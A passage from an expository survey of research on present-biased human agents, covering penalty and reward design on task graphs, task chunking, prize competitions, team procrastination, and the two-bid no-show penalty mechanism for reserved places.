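With deletions alone, the designer needs a reward of 4, and the agent takes the shortcut, spending 2 and gaining 2. With penalties, the designer puts a tiny fee on every turn onto the shortcut. A reward barely above 2 is then enough, because the agent always expects to take the shortcut soon. At each stage it prefers to take one more tiny step and leave the shortcut for next time, because the next fee counts only half. It keeps postponing the shortcut this way until it has done the whole job the long way.

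The designer saves almost half the reward, but the agent spends at least 8 to earn about 2. In this literature, a "more efficient" scheme is one that lets the designer promise a smaller reward, and it can leave the agent much worse off.

### An algorithm for setting penalties

Finding the best penalties is also NP-hard, but Albers and Kraft gave an efficient algorithm for finding penalties that never require more than twice the smallest possible reward.

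1. Label each edge with the perceived cost of taking it.
2. Starting from an empty graph, add edges in order of their labels, lowest first, until they connect the start to the goal. Call the connecting path P and its highest label ϱ. Every route to the goal has at least one edge with a label of ϱ or more, and penalties can only raise labels. No scheme of penalties can therefore work with a reward below ϱ/β.
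3. From every node, find the cheapest route to the goal.
4. Set the penalties. Edges on P carry none, and neither do the edges of cheapest routes that start from nodes off P. Where the cheapest route from a node on P leaves P, its first edge gets a penalty equal to the cost of the most expensive edge between that node and the point where the route meets P again. Every other edge gets a penalty of 3ϱ/β, which is enough to keep the agent off it.

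A reward of 2ϱ/β now gets the agent to the goal. On any cheapest route, each penalty equals the cost of a different edge, so the penalties at most double the cost of finishing from any node. The agent's perceived cost is therefore at most 2ϱ while it is on P. If it leaves P, it accepts a penalty at least as large as the cost of any single step on the detour, so no later step makes it quit.

For the course, the algorithm finds the deadline. Path P has no project in week 1 and one project in each of the other weeks. Its highest label is 6, so no scheme works with a reward below 12. The algorithm puts a penalty of 36 on reaching the end of week 2 with nothing done and guarantees success with a reward of 24, though 12 is enough.

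In the three-path graph from the previous section, the cheapest route is not on P. The algorithm minimises the largest perceived cost along the way rather than the total cost, so it chooses the path through c and d. It puts a penalty of 16 on the first step towards a, because that step is the most expensive on the cheapest route. The agent then incurs a total cost of 24, down from 26 without penalties, but the penalty also blocks the route that costs 20.

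Albers and Kraft also proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always get within a factor of 1.08192 of the smallest reward. This factor is the maximum of 1 + β(1 − β)^4, reached at β = 1/5. At β = 0.8 the expression is only 1.0013. Keeping only the cheapest path still guarantees a factor of 1/β here, so the new algorithm improves on this only for agents with β below 1/2.

### Rewards along the way

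A designer who cannot restrict the agent's choices may be able to split the reward across intermediate stages, but in some projects this doesn't help. Albers and Kraft's 2018 paper describes Bob, who will receive 1 for washing Alice's car. The car gets dirtier, so the job costs i/50 on day i, and Bob has β = 1/3. He puts it off every day until day 50, then gives up because even washing it tomorrow no longer seems worthwhile. A deadline on day 16 works, because the job then costs 0.32 and Bob values the reward at 0.33. Intermediate rewards do not stop him from waiting. If the car can wait 100 days, Bob will wash it on the last day or not at all, and Alice would have to pay 6 to get it washed.

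In other projects, intermediate rewards motivate the agent at no cost to the designer, because he never collects them. Suppose that washing the car costs Bob 1 and mowing the lawn afterwards costs him 6, and Alice offers 10 for doing both. Bob perceives a net gain of (10 − 6)/3 − 1 = 1/3, so he washes the car. He now faces an immediate cost of 6 for a reward that he values at 3.33, so he stops. Alice only wanted the car washed, and she pays nothing for it.

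The 10 is an imaginary option, like the one that made the flexible loan attractive to a naive buyer. Kleinberg and Oren foresaw such "exploitive" solutions when they posed the problem of placing rewards. Albers and Kraft then studied a designer who pays only for the rewards that the agent collects. They proved that deciding whether a given budget is enough is NP-complete (NP-hard, but with solutions that are easy to check), even when the budget is zero and the designer must get the whole project done for nothing. An efficient algorithm that approximated the smallest budget within any factor would have to return zero whenever zero is enough, so no such algorithm exists unless P = NP.

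Tang and colleagues studied designers who pay for every reward they place, whether or not the agent collects it. Finding the smallest budget is also NP-hard in this setting, but an algorithm can stay within a factor of 2n of it, which is a weak guarantee for large projects.

### A principal that wants particular steps

The designers so far only want the agent to finish, but an employer or a doctoral advisor may also care how the work gets done. In a 2019 model by Oren and Soker, the agent's reward is fixed and each step it takes brings the principal some gain. The principal therefore wants to steer the agent onto a particular path. According to *How to Guide a Present-Biased Agent Through Prescribed Tasks?* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2024), Oren and Soker proved that deciding whether any set of deletions achieves this is NP-complete, even if steps have only two different costs. With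 two costs, the problem becomes manageable if the path has only a few of the cheaper steps.

Belova and colleagues let the principal prescribe a set of steps, not necessarily a whole path, and allow it to delete or add only a limited number. In their example, a PhD student with β = 1/3 expects a reward of 24 and values it at 8. The first project costs 6, and three routes lead on from it:

- three projects costing 2 each
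- a project costing 1, then one costing 6
- the same project costing 1, then two costing 3 and 7.

The student initially plans to take the first route, at a perceived cost of 6 + 6/3 = 8. After the first project, the second route looks better, at 1 + 6/3 = 3 compared with 3.33 for the first. After the project costing 1, the student changes plans again, because 3 + 7/3 = 5.33 is less than 6. The total cost is 17.

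The advisor's favourite project is the one costing 6 at the end of the second route. If the advisor leaves only that route, the perceived cost at the start is 6 + 7/3 = 8.33 and the student never begins. The advisor can instead delete only the project costing 3. The student still starts because of the first route, then does the work the advisor wanted at a total cost of 13, which leaves both the student and the advisor better off.

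Finding such a deletion is NP-hard, even if the reward is only 48 or no route has more than eight steps. Belova and colleagues found a method that is efficient when routes are short and the principal makes few deletions. The principal simulates the agent and records every route the agent plans along the way. If the agent misses a prescribed step, at least one of the principal's deletions must come from these planned routes, because deletions elsewhere would not change the agent's decisions. The principal tries each possible deletion and repeats the simulation. With at most eight steps on any route and two deletions, there are at most 4,096 cases, however large the project.

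This method makes the problem fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that its running time can grow very fast with a chosen parameter, here the number of deletions combined with the length of the routes, but only polynomially with input size. Limiting the number of deletions alone isn't known to be enough. Belova and colleagues proved the problem W[1]-hard in that number, so a fixed-parameter algorithm for it would yield one for a wide class of problems that have no known fixed-parameter algorithm.

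A principal can also add steps. Suppose the advisor has already chosen the whole sequence of projects, but the total effort puts the student off. The advisor could add shortcuts that the student will plan to take but then skip. Belova and colleagues showed that choosing these shortcuts is also intractable in general.

*Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* allows both deletions and additions and minimizes the total number of changes. In its example, an engineer with β = 1/2 discounts a reward of 36 to 18. The engineer can start towards a or b, and either first step takes 10 units of effort. From b, a quick route to the goal takes 2 and then 10, while the thorough evaluation that the team leader wants takes two steps of 10. From a, the engineer can finish in two steps of 8.

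The engineer takes the quick route through b. If the leader only blocks that route, the engineer goes to a and finishes from there, because the thorough route then has a perceived cost of 20 at the start. The leader therefore also adds a link from a to b that costs 1. The engineer heads for a, planning to do the two steps of 8. At a, crossing to b and doing the evaluation has a perceived cost of 1 + 20/2 = 11, compared with 8 + 8/2 = 12 for the original plan, so the engineer crosses over and does the evaluation. This time, achieving the leader's aims raises the engineer's total cost from 22 to 31.

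The paper's main result is an algorithm that is fast when the graph has small treewidth and the routes to the goal have few possible costs. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, which has treewidth 1. If no route has more than 20 steps and each step has a whole-number cost of at most 10, there are at most 201 possible costs. The algorithm guesses each node's distance from the goal after the changes. It then works through the graph in small overlapping pieces, finding the lowest-cost changes that match the guess and make the agent follow the prescribed steps.

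The treewidth and the number of different costs both matter. The problem is NP-hard even at treewidth 2 if costs can take many different values. The proof uses the problem of picking one number from each of several lists so that they add up to a given total. So even in a project with a simple layout, it can be hard to make the remaining costs add up to exactly the right amount.

### Goals and bonuses for steady work

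Many everyday tasks are simpler than a general graph because the agent only decides how much to do each day. Akagi, Marumo and Kurashima (2023) studied such tasks, for example meeting an annual sales target, in *Analytically Tractable Models for Decision Making under Present Bias*. A naive agent has T periods to reach a progress goal θ and earn a reward R. Making progress Δ in one period has cost Δ^α, with α above 1, so spreading the work evenly minimizes the total cost.

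Unless it has given up, the agent in this model closes a share γ/(T − t + γ) of the remaining distance to the goal in period t, where γ = β^(1/(α−1)). A time-consistent agent has γ = 1 and does the same amount every period. With α = 2, β = 0.3 and ten periods, the agent does only 3 per cent of the work in the first period and leaves 45 per cent for the last.

An agent whose β is at least a threshold, β₀, either refuses the task at the outset or completes it. If β is below β₀, some combinations of goal and reward make the agent start and then quit. For α = 2, the threshold lies between 0.5 and 0.71. It is about 0.57 for ten periods and falls slowly towards 0.5 as the project gets longer. Agents with β below 1/e (about 0.368) are at risk of quitting midway whatever the value of α.

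A designer who wants as much progress as possible from a given reward should therefore treat the two groups differently. For agents at or above the threshold, the best goal with α = 2 is √(R(T − 1 + β)), and a goal out of reach would achieve nothing, because the agent would not start. For agents below the threshold, the highest goal that they will reach is

√(βR) × (1 + β)(1 + β/2)(1 + β/3) … (1 + β/(T − 1)).

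A higher goal whose reward the agent never collects may produce more progress. This requires β to be below β₀, though that alone is not sufficient. Akagi and colleagues found that such a goal tends to work best when β is small, the project is long and α is large. If α is close to 1, a big burst of work near the end is not very costly, so the agent puts off most of the work and has made little progress when it quits.

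The designer can also split the reward into instalments, each with its own goal. For agents at or above the threshold, a single reward at the end is best. With α = 2, this holds down to β = 0.5. If β is at most √2 − 1, or about 0.41, the best schedule pays a small reward in every period. Between these two values of β, the best interval between payments is roughly β²/(1 − 2β) periods, rounded up. For β = 0.48, this means a reward every six periods.

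The table applies these formulas to an agent with β = 0.3 and α = 2, over 100 periods and with a total reward of 100 on offer.

| Scheme | Progress made | Agent's effort cost | Reward collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal of 24.3, which the agent reaches | 24.3 | 38 | 100 |
| One goal of 54.4, which the agent abandons after period 95 | 32.7 | 16 | 0 |
| A reward of 1 in every period for progress of 0.55 | 54.8 | 30 | 100 |

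The unreachable goal produces about a third more progress than the reachable one, and the designer pays nothing. But small regular payments produce far more progress than either, and leave the agent better off than a single reward does. With ten periods instead of 100, the single goal that produces the most progress is one the agent can reach. A time-consistent agent would make progress of 100 over the 100 periods for the same reward, at an effort cost of exactly 100.

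### Whether bait harms the agent

An obvious objection to unclaimed rewards is that they deceive people. Alice gets her car washed by promising money that she expects never to pay. Akagi and colleagues warn that such rewards raise ethical concerns and can reduce people's motivation, and their analysis of instalments excludes them. The models don't capture this possible loss of motivation, because a naive agent pursues such a reward every time, while an employee who has missed one impossible target may not believe in the next.

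Kleinberg and Oren reply that some false expectations arise without anyone deceiving the person, and may even benefit them. For example, a beginner takes up the violin believing they will work hard enough to become a concert violinist. When the serious training begins, they find it too demanding and settle for playing as an amateur, which they turn out to value.

The earlier fork example has the same structure. The agent there earns a reward of 20 at a total cost of 17, although it would never have started without the branch it didn't take. A sophisticated agent would foresee taking the easier branch and refuse to start, missing a gain of 3. By the long-run standard, the naive agent's mistake leaves it better off. This defence of naivety works only if finishing is worth more to the agent than it costs, which is not true of Bob and the car.

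Kleinberg and Oren suggested allowing designers to place rewards only where the agent will collect them. That would protect Bob, but an agent can also lose from a reward it collects. In Akagi and colleagues' model with ten periods, α = 2 and a reward of 100, an agent with β = 0.6, which is above the threshold, makes the most progress when the goal is about 31. The agent reaches this goal and collects the 100, but it leaves so much of the work until late that its effort costs about 118.

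## Splitting a task for people with different levels of bias

The designers in the previous section knew the agent's β, but a teacher who sets the same project for a whole class knows at most how β varies among the students. Kleinberg and Oren solved a simple case of designing for such a group, where the designer can only choose where to cut a single task into steps.

### Where to cut

The task takes total effort c and brings a reward r at the end, with c < r. The designer knows only that β is uniform between 0 and 1 across the population, so 25 per cent of people have a β of 0.75 or more. At each step, a person either does the step or quits for good. The designer wants as many people as possible to finish.

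A step's bottleneck is the lowest β at which a person will do it. If the designer leaves the task whole, a person does it when c ≤ βr, so the bottleneck is c/r. For a task with c = 3 and r = 4, the bottleneck is 0.75, and 25 per cent of people finish. A time-consistent agent would finish and gain 1 however the designer split the task.

Now cut the task into a first step costing x and a second costing c − x. A person who has reached the second step does it when c − x ≤ βr, so its bottleneck is (c − x)/r. At the first step, x is immediate and everything else lies in the future, so the person begins when x + β(c − x) ≤ βr. The bottleneck there is x/(x + r − c). A larger x raises the first bottleneck and lowers the second. Only people above both will finish, so the best cut makes them equal:

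(c − x)/r = x/(x + r − c), which gives x = √(r(r − c)) − (r − c).

With c = 3 and r = 4, x is 1, so the steps cost 1 and 2. Both bottlenecks are 0.5, and half the population finishes, which is more than with any other split.

| Steps | First bottleneck | Second bottleneck | Finish | Start, then quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | – | 25% | 0% |
| 2, then 1 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 33% | 0% |
| 1.5, then 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.375 | 40% | 0% |
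| 1, then 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5, then 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.625 | 37.5% | 29% |

For k steps, let V be the reward minus the cost of the steps still to do. V starts at r − c and rises to r as the person completes the steps. Each step costs exactly the amount by which it raises V, so a person does it if that rise is at most β times the new V. The bottleneck is therefore 1 minus the ratio of the old V to the new one. The k ratios always multiply to (r − c)/r, so the smallest of them is as large as possible when all are equal. The share of people who finish is then

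(1 − c/r)^(1/k).

Kleinberg and Oren proved this by induction on k. With four steps in the example, the costs are about 0.41, 0.59, 0.83 and 1.17, and about 71 per cent of people finish. Getting 90 per cent to finish takes 14 steps.

Under the best split, every step has the same bottleneck, so anyone willing to do the first step is willing to do the rest. It therefore makes no difference whether people know their own bias. A naive person who starts will finish, as they expected, and a sophisticated person foresees no later failure. With the 0.5 and 2.5 split, however, 29 per cent of a naive population would do the first step and then quit without a reward, while sophisticated people with the same β would refuse to start.

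### What the formula leaves out

Extra steps add no cost in this model, but in practice a person has to stop, remember where they were and start again. If each step adds 0.2 to the total cost, the best number of steps is four, and 47 per cent of people finish. With a fifth step, the total cost would equal the reward of 4, and nobody would finish.

The assumption that β is uniform matters less. The best split makes the highest bottleneck as low as possible, so it is best for any distribution of β, and only the percentages change. With β uniform between 0.6 and 1, everyone would finish the task if it were split into steps of 1 and 2, compared with 62.5 per cent if it were left whole.

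A more serious limitation is that the model does not let people wait. If they could put off the first step for a day without penalty, every naive person would, because a cost of 1 tomorrow feels like only β today. The formula therefore applies to tasks with a fixed timetable, where missing a step means dropping out.

### Chunks that compete with other options

In *Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents*, Halpern and Saraf (2023) let the designer of a task graph cut any edge into up to k pieces, called chunks. They restore the agent's other options, so after each chunk the agent can still take any other step that was open to it before the first. Without this rule, the designer's problem would be trivial, because a first chunk that costs nothing would lock the agent into the whole task. That would also be unrealistic, since few people finish an essay just because they have opened the file.

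The agent is naive and does not quit in this version. For an edge on the cheapest path, the best chunks grow by a factor of 1/(1 − β) each time. With β = 0.5, each chunk is twice as large as the one before. The agent then treats this edge as if its β were

1 − (1 − β)^k,

while keeping its true β for every other edge. Two chunks raise an effective β of 0.5 to 0.75, and three raise it to 0.875.

Two chunks are enough to stop an agent with β = 0.8 from procrastinating on the fan graph described earlier, where the job gets 20 per cent harder each day. If the first day's job, which costs 1, is split into chunks of 1/6 and 5/6, starting now has a perceived cost of 1.25/6 + 5/6, or about 1.04. Waiting until tomorrow has a perceived cost of 1.2, so the agent starts. The second chunk also has a perceived cost of about 1.04, so the agent finishes, at a total cost of 1. A time-consistent agent would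 do the whole job on the first day with or without the split.

This result depends on half-finished work being lost. In Halpern and Saraf's model, an agent that stops after the first chunk faces the full job tomorrow. If the agent kept the benefit of that chunk and only the remainder got harder, it would compare 1.25 times the remainder today with 1.2 times the remainder tomorrow and put off the second chunk, just as it put off the whole job. Splitting a task therefore helps more when unfinished work quickly loses its value.

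Splitting every edge into k chunks lowers the worst possible cost ratio from (1/β)^n to (1/(1 − (1 − β)^k))^n, where n is the number of nodes. For β = 0.8 and n = 30, two chunks lower the worst case from about 808 to 3.4, and three lower it to about 1.3. Halpern and Saraf showed that the ratio stays below a constant if the number of chunks per edge grows in proportion to n. The formula implies that it only needs to grow in proportion to log n.

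Edges off the cheapest path are best cut differently from edges on it. In one of Halpern and Saraf's examples, an agent with β = 0.5 has three routes and the designer can use three chunks. The cheapest route costs 65 and then 2, the middle route costs 14 and then 60.1, and the agent prefers the most expensive route, which has a perceived cost of 76. Three chunks are not enough to make the agent take the cheapest route. Doubling chunks of 2, 4 and 8 on the middle route also fail, because the perceived cost at the last chunk is 76.1, just above 76. Chunks of 3.55, 3.55 and 6.9 work. During the early chunks, the agent expects to switch to the cheapest route, so these chunks can be larger than usual without deterring the agent.

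### Computing the best chunks

Finding the best edges to delete from a task graph is NP-hard, but finding the best way to split its edges into chunks is easy. Deleting an edge can change the agent's plans at every earlier node. Splitting an edge leaves its total cost the same, so it affects the agent's choice only at the node where the edge begins, and the designer can treat each node separately.

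If every edge can have up to k chunks, Halpern and Saraf's algorithm finds the edges the agent could be persuaded to take, then the cheapest path through those edges. It splits only the edges on that path, since splitting the others would make them more tempting. If the designer has k chunks for the whole graph, the algorithm instead finds the fewest chunks that each edge needs and chooses the path that makes the best use of the budget. In both cases, the running time grows roughly in proportion to the number of edges times k.

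Splitting a task for several types of agent at once is harder than for one type. For two values of β, Halpern and Saraf gave an efficient algorithm that minimises the two agents' combined cost, sometimes by sending them along different paths. To separate them, it looks for chunks that one agent will accept and the other will find as unattractive as possible. For more than two types, their efficient method works only if all the agents must take the same path. It chooses the chunks from last to first, making each one the largest that every type will accept.

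Suppose a class contains people with β = 0.5 and β = 0.8, and the job is the fan's first day, which costs 1 today and 1.2 tomorrow. The last chunk can cost at most 0.6, because people with β = 0.5 weigh today's cost twice as heavily as tomorrow's. The chunk before it can cost 0.3, which leaves 0.1 for the first. People with β = 0.8 need only two chunks, but using three adds no cost for them in this model. Halpern and Saraf leave open how to chunk a graph when β varies continuously, as it does in Kleinberg and Oren's single task.

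The chunks are only suggestions, like those a teacher or a to-do-list app might make. The designer still needs to know β, which the agents cannot report because they are naive.

### Racing a rival

A designer can also leave the task as it is and let agents compete. For example, an instructor could give a little extra credit to the first student who submits a project. *Competition Alleviates Present Bias in Task Completion* (Saraf, Karlin and Morgenstern, 2020) models a race between two naive agents with the same β on the same task graph. Every step takes one unit of time, the first to finish wins a prize r, and the agents split it equally if they tie. Neither agent can quit. Saraf and colleagues look for Nash equilibria, in which neither agent departs from its route given the other's route.

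For time-consistent agents, a prize can only distort the choice of route. Suppose a project takes three days at a cost of 10, four days at a cost of 7, or five days at a cost of 5. Without a prize, both agents choose the five-day route. With a prize of 12, the only equilibrium without randomisation is for both to take the three-day route, and each doubles its effort to collect 6. With a prize of 8, there is no such equilibrium, because whichever routes they take, one of them gains by switching.

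Biased agents on the fan are different. The quickest way to finish is also the cheapest, so racing pushes them towards what they should do anyway. As before, let b = 1/β and let μ be the factor by which the job grows each day. If the rival is going to finish on the first day, acting at once has a perceived cost of b − r/2, and waiting has a perceived cost of μ and wins nothing. Acting at once is therefore an equilibrium if

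r ≥ 2(b − μ).

With β = 0.8 and μ = 1.2, the prize need only be 0.1, a tenth of the cost of the job.

The small prize makes prompt work an equilibrium, but not the only one. If the rival will delay until day 30, finishing on day 5 and finishing on day 6 both win the whole prize, so the prize gives the agent no reason to hurry, and the agent puts the job off each day as before. The prize matters only on day 29, when finishing wins all of it and waiting wins half, but by then the job is about 198 times as hard as at the start. It is therefore still an equilibrium for both agents to delay to the end, for any prize up to 2(b − μ)μ^(n−1), which is about 19.8 here. The theory does not determine which outcome two real competitors would reach. It also assumes that each agent correctly predicts its rival's delay but not its own, even though the two have the same bias.

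The result extends beyond the fan to any graph where the cheapest path is also the only quickest one. Saraf and colleagues proved that a prize of 2b times the cost of the most expensive step on that path is always enough. If the path has ten steps costing 1 each and β = 0.8, a prize of 2.5 is enough, which is a quarter of the total cost. With m competitors, the prize has to be m/2 times as large, so the amount per person stays the same. A prize achieves more than the same money spent on payments for individual steps because it remains at stake throughout. In one of their examples, an agent could leave the cheapest path at every step, and a single prize replaces the payments that would otherwise be needed at each one.

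On other graphs, a larger prize can lead the agent to take a worse path. In one example with β = 0.1, a prize of 1 keeps the agent on the same path as its rival. With a prize of 300, it leaves for a shortcut whose last step costs 100. When it reaches that step, the cost feels like 1,000, so it takes a slow route instead and loses the race. Saraf and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds the smallest prize that makes the agent follow a chosen path, or shows that no prize will.

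A designer who does not know each competitor's bias needs to know how common extreme bias is. Saraf and colleagues draw each agent's bias parameter b independently from a known distribution. They study an equilibrium on the fan in which agents with b below some threshold act immediately and the rest delay to the end.

- If b is uniform between μ and some maximum, a prize of twice the difference makes everyone act at once. In this equilibrium, a smaller prize has no effect on anyone.
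- If large values of b become exponentially rarer, a prize that grows in proportion to n keeps the average cost ratio below a constant.
- If the chance that b exceeds μ by more than y is 1/(1 + y), very strong bias is fairly common. A prize of 20 then makes 90 per cent of agents act at once, but with μ = 1.2 and n = 30 the others raise the average cost to about 25 times the minimum.

Adding more competitors does not fix the last case. Even as the number of competitors goes to infinity, the prize per person needed to make a given agent act immediately stays about the same.

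### Working in a team

On a group project, one member's delay can affect how hard the others work. *Collaborative Procrastination* (Anagnostopoulos, Gionis and Parotsidis, 2020) models a project in which each member does a separate part and can see how far the others have got. A member who is ahead feels discouraged, and one who is behind feels pressure to catch up. In a team of two, the model multiplies a member's bias parameter b by γ raised to the power of the gap in progress, measured as a fraction of the task, and sets the result to 1 if it would be lower.

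In the first example, γ = 4 and both members have the same task. The first half costs 1.5, the second half costs 1.75, each period of waiting with work unfinished costs 1, and there are three periods. Alone, a member with b = 2 does both halves without waiting, which costs 3.25 in total. A member with b = 4 waits a period first, which brings the total to 4.25. When they work together, the first member is half a task ahead after one period, so its b doubles to 4. It then perceives a cost of 7 for finishing now and 5.75 for waiting, so it waits. The team's total cost rises from 7.5 to 8.5. Two time-consistent members would both finish without waiting, stay level throughout, and have a total cost of 6.5.

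Teamwork can also help. In a second example, with different costs and one more period, the slower member has b = 6. Seeing a teammate half a task ahead halves b to 3, so the member starts a period earlier and the total cost falls from 7.2 to 6.2. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues proved that if the remaining cost never rises over time, teamwork can raise the team's total cost by at most a factor of n, the number of periods. Under one further condition, it can also lower the cost by a factor proportional to n.

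When all members have the same task, each member's progress stays between what the most biased and the least biased member would make alone. The least biased member therefore cannot do better by joining and may do worse. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues regard this as a limitation, since rivalry within a team might spur its best member on. A manager can efficiently find the best pairs for identical tasks by computing the cost of every possible pair. Finding the best way to assign n people to n different tasks in one team is NP-hard.

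Teammates may also influence each other because they prefer to do an unpleasant task in company, as Cerrone (2021) assumes in *Doing it when others do*. Each person's timing then depends on when they expect the other to act, which can reduce procrastination or make it worse.

*Teamwork as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Fahn and Hakenes, 2017) studies sophisticated agents who use a team as a commitment device. Effort is unpleasant now and its benefits come a period later, so an agent with β = 0.8 working alone puts in only 80 per cent of the effort it would have chosen in advance. Two such agents can agree to share their output and work harder. Each is tempted to take half of the partner's output while working on a private project, but if either does, the team breaks up for good and both go back to working too little.

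That threat doesn't deter time-consistent agents from free-riding. They already work the right amount alone, so they lose nothing if the team breaks up, and any such agreement collapses. Biased agents can sustain the full effort under the agreement if the long-run discount factor δ is high enough. The minimum δ is about 0.96 for β = 0.8 and 0.86 for β = 0.5, so a stronger bias can make a team more stable. This can hold even when teamwork itself raises productivity. With a 5 per cent gain, a pair with β = 0.5 can sustain the best effort with δ as low as 0.81, while a time-consistent pair needs 0.90.

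Naive agents are harder to hold to such an agreement, because they expect to work well alone in future and do not fear losing the team. *Procrastination in Teams* (Gans and Landry, 2016), however, finds that naive, biased teammates can help a team perform at its best and can eliminate inefficient free-riding, but only under a more flexible account than usual of how naive people revise their beliefs when they encounter their own bias.

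Fahn and Hakenes cite a study by Bauer, Chytilová and Morduch in South India as evidence that people use groups for self-control. Among women who borrowed, those with present-biased preferences were particularly likely to borrow from microcredit institutions, where members meet weekly and are jointly responsible for repayment. This is consistent with groups serving as commitment devices, but the women may have joined for other reasons.

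## Reserving scarce places when people fail to show up

In the races and team projects of the previous section, everyone could finish the task. Places in a cycling class, squash court bookings and doctor's appointments are limited, so a person who books one and doesn't show up also keeps someone else from using it.

*Penalty Bidding Mechanisms for Allocating Resources and Overcoming Present Bias* (Ma, Meir and colleagues, 2019) gives several examples of people failing to use places they reserved. Turnstyle, a Boston fitness company, had 40 to 50 no-shows and late cancellations a day when it opened its first indoor cycling studio. Organizers of free events report no-show rates of up to 50 per cent, and studies of outpatient clinics report 23 to 34 per cent. Many organizers now charge a no-show fee, which is $20 at Turnstyle. They have to guess what fee is large enough to change behaviour without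 stopping people from booking. The paper's mechanism instead lets the people who want the places bid on the fee.

### Booking now, deciding later

In this model, several agents compete for m identical places in period 0. In period 1, each agent with a place learns v₁, its immediate value from attending, which is usually negative because attending takes time and effort. The agent then decides whether to attend. An agent that attends gets a benefit w in period 2, such as better health, and an agent that stays away pays a penalty z in period 1.

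When the moment comes, attending feels like v₁ + βw and staying away feels like −z. The agent therefore attends if

v₁ ≥ −z − βw.

A price that the agent pays whether or not it attends would appear on both sides of the comparison between attending and not attending and cancel out, so in this model charging people in advance does not make them more likely to attend.

At booking, the cost and the benefit both lie in the future, so the agent wants to attend whenever v₁ + w ≥ 0, which is also the long-run standard. A no-show penalty of (1 − β)w makes the agent later attend in those same cases. For a time-consistent agent (β = 1), the penalty is zero. If each attendance is also worth W to other people, for example because a full class is more motivating, the ideal penalty is W + (1 − β)w.

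### Bidding on the penalty

Ma, Meir and two other colleagues (2016) solved the problem for time-consistent agents in *Contingent Payment Mechanisms for Resource Utilization*, which introduced the contingent second-price mechanism. Each agent bids the largest no-show penalty it would accept in return for the place. The highest bidder gets the place and pays nothing if it attends, but pays the second-highest bid if it doesn't. With m places, the m highest bidders win, and the penalty is the highest losing bid.

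Suppose an agent can attend with probability p and gains g when it does. If it faces a penalty z for not showing up, its expected utility is pg − (1 − p)z, so the largest penalty it will accept is pg/(1 − p). This maximum rises steeply with p, so reliable agents bid high.

Suppose Ann and Ben want the same court. Ann can come one time in ten and would gain 10 from playing. Ben can come nine times in ten and would gain 1. In an ordinary second-price auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid whether or not they attend, Ann bids 1 and Ben bids 0.9. Ann wins, and the court is empty nine times out of ten. If they instead bid the penalty they would pay for not showing up, Ann bids 1.11 and Ben bids 9, so Ben wins and the court is empty one time in ten.

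Giving the court to Ben is an improvement only if its use benefits someone besides the player. Counting only the players' gains, giving it to Ann is worth 1 on average and giving it to Ben is worth 0.9, so Ben is the better choice only when each use is worth more than 0.125 to others. Ma and colleagues proved that the contingent second-price mechanism achieves the highest rate of use among mechanisms that always assign the place and meet several other conditions. To maximize total welfare, the organizer should instead cap the penalty at W, the value of each use to others, and let agents who accept the full cap bid an up-front payment on top. When W is zero, this becomes the ordinary auction. Time-consistent agents already make the right decision on the day, so when their attendance benefits no one else, a penalty only makes some of them attend when it isn't worth it.

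### An agent that wants a larger penalty

Present bias gives the penalty a second purpose and makes the mechanism fail. Suppose a sophisticated agent has β = 0.5, a cost of attending of 6 and a later benefit of w = 10, and can attend with probability 0.8.

On a day when it can attend, the agent compares a cost of 6 with a perceived benefit of 5 plus the penalty it would avoid. It goes only if z is at least 1. Its expected utility at the time of booking is therefore

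- −z if z is below 1, because it never attends and always pays
- 0.8 × (10 − 6) − 0.2z = 3.2 − 0.2z if z is 1 or more.

The present-biased agent's expected utility jumps from almost −1 to 3.0 when the penalty z reaches 1, then falls slowly to 0 at z = 16. A time-consistent agent's expected utility is 3.2 − 0.2z from z = 0, so a smaller penalty is always better for it.

In the contingent second-price mechanism, no single bid is best for the biased agent whatever its rivals bid. If the highest rival bid is 5, the agent wants to win, because it will attend and gain 2.2 on average. If the highest rival bid is 0.5, it wants to lose, because it would never attend and would pay 0.5 for nothing. But any bid that beats 5 also beats 0.5, so the agent cannot choose its best bid without knowing the rival bids.

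The ordinary auction does no better. The sophisticated agent bids 0 in it, since it knows that without a penalty it will never go.

### The two-bid mechanism

Ma and colleagues' solution is to let winners choose a penalty above the one that the auction sets.

1. Each agent bids the largest minimum penalty it would accept.
2. The m highest bidders get the places. The highest losing bid becomes the floor.
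3. Each winner names its own penalty, which can be the floor or anything above it. It pays this penalty if it does not attend, and otherwise pays nothing.

The sophisticated agent in the example bids 16. If the floor is 0.5, the agent raises its penalty to 1 and expects to gain 3.0. If the floor is 5, the agent keeps its penalty at 5 and expects to gain 2.2. Time-consistent agents never raise their penalties, so when all agents are time-consistent, the outcome is the same as in the contingent second-price mechanism.

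The main theorem is that bidding one's true maximum is a dominant strategy, meaning that no other bid does better, whatever the rivals bid. This holds for any β and β̂, and the organizer doesn't need to know either. The proof works backward from the end.

A winner pays exactly the penalty it names, so it does best by naming the permitted penalty that maximizes its expected utility. Let U(f) be that maximum when the lowest permitted penalty is f. Raising f only removes options, so U(f) never increases with f.

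Expected utility U(f) can jump up as the penalty grows, as it does at z = 1 in the example, but it cannot jump down. A slightly larger penalty costs the agent only slightly more on the days it stays away. It may also make the agent attend on some days, but on those days attending is at least as good as paying, judged from period 0. At a floor of zero, U is at least 0. At very high floors it is negative, because the model assumes that having to attend on every occasion, whatever the cost, is worse than having no place. So there is a largest floor, b, at which U is exactly 0.

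The losing bids set the floor an agent faces if it wins, so its own bid does not affect that floor. Winning is worthwhile when the floor is at most b and harmful when it is higher. An agent that bids b therefore wins when winning is worthwhile and loses when it is harmful. A higher bid adds only wins that no choice of penalty could make worthwhile, and a lower bid may give up worthwhile ones.

In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, two sophisticated agents compete for one place.

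| | Cost | Later benefit | Able to attend | β | Bid in ordinary auction | Bid in two-bid mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 10 | 16 | 80% | 0.5 | 0 | 24 |
| Agent 2 | 6 | 10 | 50% | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |

The ordinary auction gives the place to agent 2, who uses it half the time, so average welfare is 2. The two-bid mechanism gives it to agent 1 with a penalty of 4, which is more than the 2 agent 1 needs. Agent 1 uses the place 80 per cent of the time, and average welfare is 4.8.

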